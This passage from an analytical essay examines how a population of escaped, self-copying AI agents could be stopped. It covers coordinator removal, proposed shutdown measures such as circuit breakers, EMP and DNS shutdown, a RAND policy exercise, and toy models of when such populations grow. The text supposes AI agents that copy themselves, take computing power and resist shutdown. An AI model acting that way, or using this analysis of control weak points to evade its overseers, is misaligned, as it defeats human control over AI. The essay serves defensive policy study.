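The specialists are the most like a human organization. Losing the agent that pays the rent hurts them most, but a defender may not notice the effect for weeks, because the others keep running until the next payment is due. Dubber and Lazar's imagined cyberweapon has this structure, with an "operations module" that directs others specialized in research, networking or writing code. They conceded in 2025 that no reliable module of this kind existed yet, and they expected communication delays between distant machines to slow the whole system.

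The order of removal also matters. Agents that lose the coordinator first can use the board to find a successor, but if the board is already gone, a new coordinator has no way to tell the others that it exists. Removing both at the same time would do more harm than the table shows for either alone, especially to the specialists.

### Published views on stopping such a population

Shutting down a population of AI agents requires someone with the authority to order it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents from different organizations that meet in an open environment nobody governs. If some of them learned to copy themselves and obtain computing power, no party could enforce a shutdown, and the organization that first deployed them might still be answerable for copies it thought it had switched off. The paper recommends limits on the number of agents and on their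 total spending. These limits have to be in place early, while the operator still has central control.

Gruetzemacher would treat accidents differently from deliberate resistance. An accident might begin when many agents start to coordinate in a way nobody intended, and disabling whatever they use to coordinate may end it. Gruetzemacher recommends doing this with automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Against an AI that fights back, the authorities would first cut it off from infrastructure such as data centers, networks and electricity, and then eliminate it before restoring service, because otherwise it could start again. The mildest responses affect at most one facility, and the harshest shut down infrastructure that billions of people depend on. OpenAI's shutdown in July would count as mild, since the company only had to switch off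 its own systems.

Vermeer examined extreme measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened humanity, but none looked reliable.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would still shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

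Shutting down the Internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate, but it would not destroy them. The most practical target may be the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be even harder because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and many private links. The people hunting the remaining copies would also have to organize without the Internet.

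Vermeer thinks using other AI programs against a rogue AI is somewhat more likely to work, though still speculative. Some programs would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while others would hunt it down. A hunter might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too, but it would have the advantage that governments could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

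This pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, so the paper barely covers a population of agents on a few thousand household devices.

RAND also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants played senior advisers to the American president. They first learned of a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker, and later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many said an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the scenario had told them that the agents were already everywhere. Participants also favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that guessed wrong could spend the first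 days of such a crisis threatening another country.

Dubber and Lazar consider whether anyone could copy a large model through a network unnoticed, and point out that hackers have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organizations without timely detection. A population of agents would also need to keep using other people's computers after the transfer.

### The case that the comparison misleads

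Research on militants asks who matters in an organization. If agents can multiply, it may be more important to ask how quickly the population gains and loses members, which is a question for ecologists. Crawley and Tanaka's model leaves leaders out entirely. In each period, a population of agents makes a joint attempt to add members, and it grows if

κp > μ

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) is the number of agents that a success adds per existing agent, and μ (mu) is the fraction of agents lost in the same period.

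If agents work alone, p doesn't depend on how many there are, so size makes no difference to whether the population grows. If they work together, p rises with their number N. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion. The population then grows only if it is larger than

N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

where p₀ is the success rate at a tested size N₀ and β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from working together. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% to replace their losses. With β at 0.035, each doubling cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but this is enough for a population of more than about 463 to grow.

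Suppose 1,000 such agents lose 200 members in each period. Working together, they gain about 221, so the population grows. A defender could make it shrink by removing any 540 agents. Closing their shared channel could have the same effect without removing any agents, because if they then worked in separate groups of 16, they would gain only about 100 per period.

The numbers in Crawley and Tanaka's model are invented, and they call their theory a toy. It assumes that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones, which favors growth. The published data they found on cyber tasks cover at most 16 agents, although OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. The model also doesn't remove centers completely, because the benefit of having more agents depends on whatever lets them cooperate.

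Cadotte adds that stopping each escaped group may not be enough. If every escaped agent leaves half a successor on average, each escape produces two agents in total, counting the original escapee, before the line dies out. With ten escapes per generation, the escaped population settles at about 20. But if the authorized population keeps doubling and a fixed share escapes, the escaped population keeps doubling too. A defender might then achieve more by slowing authorized copying, which has little to do with decapitation, than by chasing escapees. Cadotte also gives an example in which either of two controls would wipe out a population if used alone, but alternating between them makes the population double every generation.

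A simpler objection is that AI agents have never had to survive as militants do, either at OpenAI or in the self-copying tests, so a runaway population is more like a failed software service than an insurgency and is a problem for the people who run data centers. Agents may also be too fragile to last without human help. Dubber and Lazar take this objection seriously but answer that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without being able to adapt. That damage doesn't show that agents could keep themselves running for years, as many insurgencies have.
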